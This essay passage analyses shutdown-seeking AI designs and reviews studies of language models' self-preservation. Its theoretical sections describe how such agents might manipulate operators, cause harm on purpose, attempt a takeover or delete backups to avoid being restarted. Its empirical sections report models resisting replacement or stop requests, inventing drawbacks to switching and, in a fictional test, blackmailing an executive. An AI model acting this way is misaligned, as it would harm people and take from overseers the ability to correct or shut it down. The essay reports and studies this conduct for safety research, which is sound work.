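An agent that has shut down can't entrench, because it is no longer running. If shutdown implies that the agent does not exist, it also can't wrongly believe that it has already succeeded, by Descartes' argument above. Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before the agent's first successful attempt. Whether the agent would entrench before that attempt depends on how sure it is that the attempt will work and on exactly what it wants the attempt to achieve.

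### An automatic stop

Goldstein and Robinson think the tripwire is perhaps the biggest advantage. Designers set up the obstacles to shutdown so that the agent can overcome them only with an ability the designers fear. The agent does its work unless it acquires that ability, in which case it uses the ability to shut itself down, and the shutdown alerts its operators to the danger.

Conitzer pictures two barriers with a simple, reliable shutdown button between them. The outer barrier is as strong as people can make it. The inner one is weaker, so that any AI capable enough to worry its makers can get through it quickly. Each worrying ability must give the AI a way through. For example, if an AI can manipulate the people it talks to but still can't reach the button, the inner barrier is too strong.

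He asks what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list *c*, he assumes that there is a list *a*, lower on every score, such that:

- **1a:** any AI with abilities *a* or greater can get through the inner barrier;
- **1b:** people will at some point try an AI with abilities *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
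- **1c:** that AI will immediately get through the barrier and press the button;
- **1d:** people will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

His informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous abilities. Suppose somebody did. Then people had already tried a weaker AI with abilities *b* (1b). That AI could reach the button (1a), and it pressed the button (1c). Nobody then built anything stronger (1d), which contradicts the supposition.

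Suppose an AI is dangerous if it scores 8 in persuasion and 6 in programming, but needs only 5 and 4 to reach its shutdown button. An AI that scored 6 and 5 would shut itself down, which would warn people. But if one generation of AIs scored 4 and 3 and the next scored 8 and 6, nobody would have tried an AI in between, and assumption 1b would be false. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how many things must go right. Assumption 1a requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, 1c requires the AI to have learned the right goal, and 1d concerns people.

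Operators might restart an AI that had shut itself down and simply make the inner barrier stronger. If they did this each time, Conitzer says, the original failsafe would be pointless, and developers could end up competing to take bigger risks. Restarting the AI would make sense only after operators had studied how it reached the button and learned something that made it safe to continue. People could ignore any other alarm too, so this problem is not specific to his proposal.

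Conitzer also worries that an AI might work for years without reaching the button, then find a way to shut down after people had come to depend on it for essential things. People could go back to a less capable model, unless the AI had shut itself down using something like a widely publicised discovery, which the older model could use too. He proposes choosing obstacles that an AI will overcome either at once or never.

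The agent might also waste its time trying to shut down. In the earlier example, working is worth about 0.89. If a failed attempt takes only an hour and the agent can still do the job afterwards, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 8%. An agent that kept believing it had a 10% chance would keep trying. But repeated failure is evidence that the obstacles are too hard, so a sensible agent's estimate should soon fall below 8%, and it would start work. Conitzer expects designers to be able to arrange this, although he thinks a straightforward version built on a current language model might well waste its effort.

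A more basic objection is that the proposal gives an agent a reason to acquire the abilities people fear. Soares and colleagues argue against building any system that searches for ways around its creators' restrictions, even if the creators expect the search to fail. Goldstein and Robinson reply that dangerous abilities are useful for most goals, so other AIs would want them too, and that a shutdown-seeking agent would use them only to shut itself down. This reply is reasonable if the abilities let the agent reach its shutdown button directly. If they don't, the agent may use them on people instead.

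### Pushing people to press the button

An agent that can't shut itself down may try to get somebody else to do it. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent, which has a normal goal as well as a shutdown goal, will do this if its designers set the value of shutdown too high. Suppose it can work honestly, which is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and leaves a 5% chance of a press. Or it can manipulate its programmers, which lowers the value of its work to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 60%. If a press is worth *c* to the agent, then

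*value of honest work = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05c*

*value of manipulation = 0.40 × 9 + 0.60c*

Manipulation is better when *c* is above about 10.7. An agent that cares only about shutdown has no honest work to lose, so anything that makes people more likely to press the shutdown button is worth doing. Soares and colleagues point out that people keep such a button for emergencies, so the agent might do harm on purpose to convince them that there is an emergency.

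Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two complaints about an agent that manipulates people into shutting it down. The manipulation might hurt people, which would make the agent unsafe, or it might succeed so often that the agent was useless. They see both problems as signs that operators have set up the agent's surroundings badly, and argue that the shutdown goal makes such mistakes survivable. In their example, an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones so that somebody will turn it off. Its operators do so, change the setup and try again.

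One change they suggest is a slow shutdown. When the agent misbehaves, the operators reduce its computing power until it can barely run and can't speed up the shutdown, and only later turn it off completely. With the same numbers as before, an agent that could get itself shut down in an hour by misbehaving would value that at 0.99, against 0.89 for working. If the shutdown took 30 hours, misbehaving would be worth only 0.74, and the agent would do better to work. Any delay longer than about 12 hours would be enough.

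This deters only an agent that prefers to be shut down sooner. If the agent valued a shutdown next week as much as one today, working would be worth 0.98, because the operators might break their promise, while misbehaving would be worth 1 however slow the shutdown. Designers would have to give the agent a reason to avoid delay, perhaps by taking away reward for every hour it runs. They would also have to slow the agent down before it could do serious harm. The animal pictures do little harm, but a first attempt at manipulation that shut down a hospital would do much more, and an agent that knew people responded faster to greater harm would have a reason to start by causing serious harm.

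Goldstein and Robinson say that a critic would have to show that nobody could design suitable surroundings. They doubt that this would be easy to show, though they leave the possibility open for superintelligent agents. Requiring critics to show this seems too demanding, since operators who rely on a safety measure need some reason to think it will work the first time it matters.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest limiting the proposal to development. Developers would first build shutdown-seeking agents to test the safety of their methods, then use the same methods to build agents with ordinary goals for the public. Users would then not have to deal with an AI that tried to get them to turn it off. But Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agents released to the public would have no tripwire. Developers would also learn little from the tests about a method's most dangerous failures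 if those failures came from the ordinary goals that the tested agents lacked.

By design, a shutdown-seeking agent breaks Thornley's rule against causing the shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad's more lenient standard in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lets an agent encourage people to stop it before it causes a catastrophe, but his reason for allowing this does not apply to an agent that threatens a catastrophe to make people stop it.

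### Making the end certain

An agent may worry that its attempt to shut down will fail and that it will never get another chance. Goldstein and Robinson consider whether it would then take power from humanity before trying to shut down. They argue that it would usually do better to try shutting down right away. A bid for power gives people a reason to block the agent, which could prevent it from shutting down. People who noticed what was happening could also let it shut down at once.

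How good this reply is depends on what would satisfy the agent. Suppose that a successful takeover would guarantee its goal and a failed one would leave it running forever. Attempting a takeover is then the better choice only if it is more likely to succeed than simply halting is to achieve the goal.

| What the agent wants | Chance that simply halting achieves it | Takeover is better if its chance of success is above |
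|---|---|---|
| This process stops | 99% | 99% |
| Nobody ever restarts it | 60% | 60% |
| Nothing like it ever runs again | 5% | 5% |

The agent in the first row would attempt a takeover only if it were almost certain of winning, so the reply works well for it. The agent in the last row would attempt one even with little prospect of success. Letting it shut down would not remove its reason to do so, because people could still build another.

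Goldstein and Robinson expect an agent that wants to be shut down permanently to be less prone to entrenchment than one that wants to be shut down temporarily. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown may set up defences to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has another goal to return to, such as making paperclips. But an agent that wants to stay off has a different motive for defences, because others could turn it back on. Conitzer expects operators to be tempted to restart it. If a company promised to keep every model's weights, as Anthropic has done, such an agent would have a lasting reason to worry about being restarted.

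Designers could avoid both problems with a goal that counts as achieved as soon as the agent stops, whatever happens later. An agent with this goal and no other would have no reason to guard its stored program or destroy it. If someone restarted it, it would want to stop again.

The goal of being shut down may be hard to teach. Goldstein and Robinson worry that an agent might instead learn to shut down as many times as possible. If its designers had repeatedly rewarded it for pressing a shutdown button, either goal would fit its training, as in the CoinRun example. An agent that wanted a million shutdowns would need somebody to restart it each time, so it would have the same reason to protect its hardware and its future as an agent that wanted a million paperclips.

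Operators' willingness to let a dangerous agent shut down removes its motive for a takeover, but also rewards it for looking as if it were about to attempt one. Operators could discourage such threats by delaying the shutdown, but the delay would have to be long enough to make threats less useful and short enough that an agent ready to fight would still prefer to wait.

### Copies, successors and bystanders

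The last row of the table might describe an agent with an unusually ambitious goal, or one with the ordinary goal of ending itself and an unusual idea of what it is. Goldstein and Robinson mention several such ideas, such as an agent thinking that it dies whenever it splits into two, or that it ceases to exist every time it changes. Either belief would make the agent's goal easy to achieve, and it might consider itself gone while the computer kept running. The agent described earlier that identifies with all its copies would be much worse, because it might destroy the world to get rid of them.

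The number of copies matters even if the agent is very good at deleting them. If it has a 99% chance of deleting each one, and the chances are independent, then

*chance of deleting all 100 copies = 0.99^100 ≈ 37%*

An agent that wanted every copy of itself deleted would have a strong reason to first gain more control over the computers that held them. It would also have a reason to delete itself last, because a copy that was deleted early could not check on the others. If every copy shared the goal, they might cooperate and delete themselves. But stored copies that aren't running can't do this, and operators might keep some that the agent did not know about. People routinely copy, compress and retrain models, so the agent would also have to decide which altered versions still counted as itself.

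An agent that cares only about one running process has none of these worries, but may leave other agents behind. Goldstein and Robinson describe a shutdown-seeking AI whose operators will turn it off once it has produced enough paperclips. It might build new AIs to handle parts of the job, and these might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the original AI would face the same difficulties in building a safe AI as humans do, and would give its assistants a shutdown goal for the same reason. This would be convincing if the agent cared about what happened after its shutdown. If it cares only about being shut down, it has a reason to worry about assistants that might get in its way, but not about what they do afterwards.

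*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown as entry into a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave. To address this concern, designers can define these states as those in which the agent has shut down without creating any remote sub-agents. According to the paper, it may be difficult in practice to measure whether an agent has created any.

Conitzer gives another reason for concern, which is that an agent that wants to shut down might keep running to help AIs it does not know. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If many similar AIs want to shut down, one AI's decision to help the others is evidence that they will help it too, so it may delay its own shutdown to help them. An agent that follows causal decision theory would not delay for this reason, because it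 counts only what its action causes, and its help does not cause theirs. Conitzer suggests that a goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might remove the incentive. He admits that the scenario may seem fanciful, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how an AI that reasons as broadly as a human would think.

An agent that doesn't care how it is shut down could endanger bystanders, because an explosion would work as surely as a button. Conitzer therefore wants the AI to end "gracefully and quickly", without much effect on the world, and thinks that research on limiting an AI's side effects could help designers to specify this. Ending gracefully can conflict with ending quickly, as with the half-finished building. An agent told to leave nothing dangerous behind has a reason to keep running while it tidies up, and Soares and colleagues suspect that a clever agent could find harmful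 ways to satisfy such an instruction. Designers could protect bystanders without a perfect definition of a graceful end by making the button by far the easiest way for the agent to shut down. This would work less well while the button was out of the agent's reach, where its operators intend to keep it.

### The button and the steps towards it

Training might teach an agent to care about pressing the shutdown button rather than about being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson point out that such an agent would have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could press it without being shut down. Conitzer imagines such an agent pressing the button repeatedly, or gathering resources to make sure that it really had pressed it. These are forms of entrenchment, which the designers chose the agent's goal partly to avoid.

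A goal that mentions only shutdown has the opposite fault, since the agent could shut itself down with an explosion. Conitzer's compromise is the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down", which rules out both the explosion and a disconnected button. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal more deeply into the agent by making all its rewards negative, as in the results of Martin and colleagues. The agent would then gain nothing from pressing a disconnected button, but it would have no reason to prefer the button to other ways of ending its existence.

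Rewarding an agent for getting close to shutdown could be worse than rewarding it when the shutdown button is pressed. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a reward meant to express what people want also expresses their beliefs about how to get it. For example, people might compare two recordings of an agent and prefer the one in which it walks towards the shutdown button, because they know where the walk leads. An agent that learns its reward from these choices may conclude that the walk is good in itself, which would give it a reason to stay on and keep walking.

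Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 100 for shutting down, which it can collect once, and can collect 1 per step by hanging about near the switch. If *γ* is the share of a reward's value that survives one step's delay, then

*value of staying for ever = 1/(1 − γ)*

At a *γ* of 0.98 this comes to 50, and the agent shuts down. At 0.99 it comes to 100, and the agent has no preference. At 0.999 it comes to 1,000, so a patient agent never shuts down, even though its designers set the shutdown reward at 100 times the reward for a step.

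Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for a small model with three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to waiting. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps on average, going round the loop earns about 0.1 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5, the agent can earn 5 per step by never leaving it, and will do so. Its reward by the measure people intended is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. The theorem shows that even a slight confusion of means and ends produces this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

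They attribute the failure to two properties. The agent can't visit the most rewarding state often, and it can often visit a state that leads there but is worth little in itself. Permanent shutdown has the first property in an extreme form, because it can happen only once. However, the theorem covers only the three-state model, and they apply it to shutdown only informally.

Video games provide some evidence that the mechanism is real. Marklund and colleagues describe a study by Borja Ibarz and others in which an agent was trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, but finishing would end the game and any chance of further reward. It received learned reward for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely.

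Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding only shutdown itself, as Goldstein and Robinson propose. That makes learning slower, because an agent that has never found the switch gets no signal that it is getting closer. Marklund and colleagues note that since 1999, designers who write rewards by hand have been able to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. In essence, the agent loses on the way back the reward it gained on the way there, so going in circles adds nothing to its total. A penalty for every step that the agent remains on would also help, if it were larger than any reward the agent could collect by waiting. If standing near the switch gave a reward of 1 per step and the penalty were 2, staying would lose 1 per step. Neither remedy is as easy to apply when the AI learns its reward from human choices, because nobody then writes down which part of the reward is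 for progress.

### Whether a self-ending agent has a reason to survive

The comparison used earlier for the coffee robot also works for an agent with a self-ending goal:

*gain from staying on = P(goal met | stays on for now) − P(goal met | halts now)*

If the goal is only that this process should stop, the second probability is 1, and the gain can never be positive. The agent therefore has no instrumental reason to survive at any time. It would welcome a power cut in the middle of its work, because the work was only a means of getting itself shut down. While nobody will turn it off, it may still seek money, influence or computing power to bring about its own end.

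More demanding goals give the agent a reason to survive. Suppose it wants never to run again, and there is a 40% chance that somebody will restart it if it shuts down today. Each month that it stays on, it can halve this chance by deleting backups. If a month's delay makes the goal worth 1% less, another month is worthwhile as long as the risk of a restart is above about 2%. The risk falls from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%, so the agent resists shutdown for five months and then shuts down. If it did not mind delay, another month would always be worthwhile, because the risk would never reach zero, and the agent would never shut down.

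A goal of being shut down therefore removes an agent's instrumental reasons to preserve itself only if any shutdown fully satisfies the goal, regardless of when or how it happens or who causes it. Each further condition, such as permanence, the deletion of copies or the use of a particular button, can give the agent a reason to survive until the condition is met. How long that reason lasts depends on how patient the agent is and how certain it can become that the condition is met.

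Other goals can also delay shutdown. Conitzer's agent should prefer shutdown to its secondary goal whenever it has the choice. But he notes that an AI with an earlier instruction to complete every objective might put off shutdown until it had done as well as it could on the secondary goal, and might make major changes to the world in the meantime. A language model's training affects how it acts on any goal its designers later give it in words, so they can't assume it will rank the two goals as they intended.

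Even an agent with the simplest self-ending goal has a reason to keep that goal, and Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may resist attempts to remove it. Operators could avoid this by turning the agent off first, which it would not resist, and then altering the stored program. But an agent that wanted never to run again would have strong reason to stop them.

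## What language models show about self-preservation

Researchers have tested how language models respond when told they will be shut down or replaced. Nobody can read a model's final goals from its weights, so these tests record only what a model writes or does. A model that resists shutdown might value survival for its own sake, might need to keep running to finish a task, or might be repeating a pattern from human writing.

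### What each explanation predicts

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes two agents that can behave identically although their goals differ. The first maximises the time it expects to spend running:

*Σ γ^t × alive_t*

where *alive_t* is 1 if the agent is running at step *t* and 0 if it isn't. The second maximises its reward *r*, so it values survival only as a means of collecting more:

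*Σ γ^t × r_t*

Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the second agent's task gives a reward of 1 at each of the next three steps, then nothing. The agent would lose 2.71 if it were stopped now and nothing if it were stopped after the third step. The first agent would lose 10 in either case if it could otherwise run forever. While the task lasts, both agents have a reason to resist being stopped, so an observer can tell them apart only by changing the situation.

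The third explanation, which Mao argues for, is that the self-preserving behaviour found so far is most likely a statistical pattern learned from text full of the human instinct to survive. This explanation does not require a model to maximise anything, and on this view current models do not work out for themselves that survival would serve their goals. A model might then resist when a prompt resembles a familiar story about a threatened character, but not when a plainer prompt has the same stakes.

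| Change to the situation | If survival is a final value | If survival is a means to finishing a task | If resistance is a learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | It depends on the wording |
| A better system will take over the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | It depends on how the prompt describes the other system |
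| Instructions rank shutdown above the task | Resistance continues if the value is strong enough | Resistance stops if the model's aim is to follow instructions | It depends on the wording |

The explanations can overlap. For example, a model might learn from human writing to value its survival for its own sake.

### Judging a replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another. Each model judged all 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Each case listed both systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The replacement always had the higher average, by up to five percentage points.

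If the current system averages 80% and the replacement 81%, a model could reasonably think the one-point gain does or doesn't justify switching, but its answer should not depend on which system it is supposed to be. Migliarini and colleagues counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the current system when that was its role, but recommended switching when it was the replacement.

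| Model | Share of cases counted as self-preservation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Random answers could not produce rates this high. If a model recommended keeping the old system with the same probability *p* in both roles, and its two answers were independent, the rate would be

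*p(1 − p)*

which is never above 25%. Random answers would also make the model vote against itself in both roles equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare.

A model might get a high score by arguing for whichever side it is assigned, as a lawyer does. To check this, the researchers also gave the models the same cases without assigning a side. The models' answers as the replacement were close to these neutral answers, but their answers as the system in use were not, at least for the models with the highest rates. The bias therefore came mostly from resisting replacement. The models could still have been acting, since they can also play the role of a system about to be replaced.

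The results fit poorly with the idea that the models wanted to survive to finish a task. The prompts described no work that only the old system could do, and a better replacement would presumably serve the organisation better. Models in the old system's role often invented drawbacks to switching, which the same models dismissed when they were the replacement. In another version, the old system was more likely to write malicious or insecure code. Six models tested on this version still had rates between 31% and 78%, although three scored lower than on the original test.

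More reasoning also reduced the bias. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% on its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% on its highest. If these models were working out an instrumental reason to survive, more reasoning should have made them better at finding it. But part of the reduction may come from models recognising that they are being tested, which reasoning may help them do. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated cut its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%.

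The same model's rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that software might care more about the continuity of its goals than about any particular copy, but it also fits a learned preference for a product line. In a test with real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether such preferences came from text about the products in the training data or from deliberate training.

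Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate is not clear evidence of good judgement. In the test with real names, it accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, at least half the time. A model that always gives way would look perfectly consistent on the main test. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures choices under constraint, not the motives behind them.

### Stopping before the work is done

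*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that several leading models of 2025 sometimes kept working after a shutdown notice. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They thought the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish some maths problems and to allow a shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority.

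In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs when the instructions warned it to allow a shutdown. In the other runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the problems or saving its work. The model complied every time when they made it clear that the shutdown took priority. It also did so when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these versions.

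If the model placed a strong final value on survival, we would expect it to resist in the last two versions, where it faced deletion or had no work left. The results fit a model that was trying to follow instructions and finish its task. They do not rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000. Google DeepMind also accepts that the model may have a mild preference for survival, and notes that the original researchers' clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Gemini may not have believed the threat. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, it raised the possibility in its reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

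A critic in the online discussion of the reanalysis argued that clear instructions did not remove the instrumental reasoning. The model may still have inferred that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, instructions might prevent this behaviour but not other harmful ways of pursuing a goal. One of the investigators replied that the results were evidence only of a narrow reason to avoid shutdown, which is to finish a particular task, and not of a general tendency, learned in training, to stay running whatever the task. The critic thought that more capable models would extend the narrow reasoning to more tasks on their own.

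*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives four reasons not to infer from the original study that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe:

- the models' task involved no significant harm;
- it was one study of one task;
- most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4;
- the reanalysis removed the effect in three models by clarifying the instructions further.

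The second and third reasons are weaker now that researchers have tested more models on more tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven newer models responded to requests to stop that were inserted into records of programming work. The 63,000 trials used two benchmarks and a set of real conversations with software developers. The models could check whether each request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the real conversations.

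The table gives the rates on the benchmark with the most resistance, which consists of command-line tasks. The last column comes from a smaller set of trials in which models could not check the request.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
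| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |

Suspicion explains Fable 5's jump from zero to 23% better than a wish to survive does, because the check did not make the shutdown any less final. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised requests in the data models were reading, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A model that ignores orders it cannot verify is harder for an outsider to sabotage, but also harder for its operator to stop in an emergency.

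In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about who sent it does not explain every refusal. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed stopping because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In about a quarter of all the failures in these conversations, the model said that the task took priority, and in another 8% it said that the task was nearly finished. A wish to go on existing was not among the main categories of explanation. But the models gave no explanation for many of their failures on the benchmarks, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real motive.

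Comparing types of request gives some evidence that does not depend on what models say about themselves. In all three settings, models resisted least when told that their task had been cancelled. This is consistent with models resisting in order to finish their tasks, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. Mentioning termination had no consistent effect. In the developer conversations, models resisted a plain request to stop more often (2.7%) than an emergency order to terminate (0.4%), but on the command-line tasks they resisted most when notified of a scheduled shutdown (6.4%).

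These trials could miss some kinds of self-preservation. For example, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would still get a perfect score. The only goals in the trials were tasks that someone had just given the model, so the results reveal little about goals it might have acquired in training. Thorstad's first reason for caution still applies, because none of the tasks would have led to a catastrophe if the model had carried on.

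### What models write about their retirement

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence in fictional tests in which it faced replacement, especially when the new model did not share its values. A model that cared only about surviving would have no reason to distinguish between successors. The distinction makes more sense if the model aimed to preserve its values, or had learned to write as a character with that aim.

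Newer Claude models seem calmer about retirement, though not entirely indifferent. *Model Welfare*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model considered retirement acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them. Anthropic had already promised to archive the weights of its public models. Seven Claude models rated how they felt about 18 topics concerning their welfare. Retirement and their lack of input on successors received the lowest ratings.

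These answers may reflect how Anthropic trained the models to discuss the subject. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them. Such answers can also change with what a model has just read. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 estimated a 41% chance that it deserved moral consideration. Its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% when it had access to documents such as a draft of its own system card.

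Mao had six models (three Claude models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B) each write 100 short descriptions of themselves and their purpose. A program then searched the texts for phrases that suggest attachment to a goal, such as "I must continue". It found them in 83% of Mistral's texts, 36% of GPT-4o's, 8% of Llama's and none of the Claude models'.

A second method gave a different ranking. It compared the overall meaning of each text with two sets of examples, one accepting an end and one expressing a desire to continue. On this measure, the Claude texts scored higher for attachment to goals than GPT-4o's, at 0.83 against 0.80. Mao attributes the difference to the first method detecting explicit talk of continuing, while the second also responds to any discussion of purpose. A model could therefore avoid one kind of phrase and still convey much the same meaning as a model that uses it.

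In the comparison of replacement with a permanent end mentioned earlier, Mao asked Claude Opus 4.7 to imagine its existence a year later, and it often brought up replacement unprompted. When a second prompt ruled out any successor, its average score for language about the future fell from 0.33 to 0.08, and the texts remained calm. Mao takes this as a sign that the calm did not depend on having a successor. But the second prompt also ruled out a future beyond that year, so almost any writer who accepted the premise would probably write less about the future.

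Mao acknowledges that the calm might also be a learned script. No measure of a model's output can distinguish a model with no preference for continuing from one that has learned not to express such a preference. The study gave the models no choice about whether to continue, so it is evidence about their wording and not about what they would do.

### Changing the pattern by changing the text

If self-preservation is a pattern learned from text, training on different text should change it. Mao trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 synthetic examples in which an AI accepted its impermanence and was indifferent to future versions of itself. Some were passages from Montaigne's essays that GPT-4o had rewritten in an AI's voice. Afterwards, the model's descriptions of itself contained less language about the future and less defence of itself and its goals. All five of Mao's measures moved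 in the predicted direction.

To check whether just any text about an AI's existence would have had the same effect, Mao trained a second copy on 500 passages in which an AI wanted to persist and grow. This copy made more explicit statements about continuing, but the meaning-based method's score for goal attachment fell from 0.95 to 0.82, when it should have risen. That method is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is attached to its own survival. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of text can change how a model writes about its end, but Mao did not test whether the trained model would accept a shutdown.

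*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training in the opposite direction, on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. The effects went beyond how the model described itself. Another AI talked to the trained model for up to eight turns, and a third scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one conversation, the trained model was a university help-desk assistant during a change of account systems. The user kept asking for a short note about an incident, but the model repeatedly recommended that the university keep the assistant available, citing the troubleshooting knowledge it had built up and the risks of the transition. The conversation scored 8 because the model clearly advocated for its own preservation but did not refuse or deceive.

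Another version of the training removed language about the model's personal stake from the answers, which still recommended keeping the model for practical reasons. This version produced less self-preservation, which suggests that language about a personal stake makes a difference. The comparison does not show what a model would do without the practical reasons.

Training can also reduce behaviour that is more harmful. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model in a fictional scenario could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs. More recent Claude models never or almost never resort to blackmail in that test.

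These results would be expected if self-preservation came from human writing, but they are also consistent with the other two explanations. Further training could make a model value survival less for its own sake, or teach it that finishing a task does not justify blackmail. To test Mao's explanation more directly, researchers would have to remove accounts of self-preservation from a model's original training text and see whether the behaviour still appeared.
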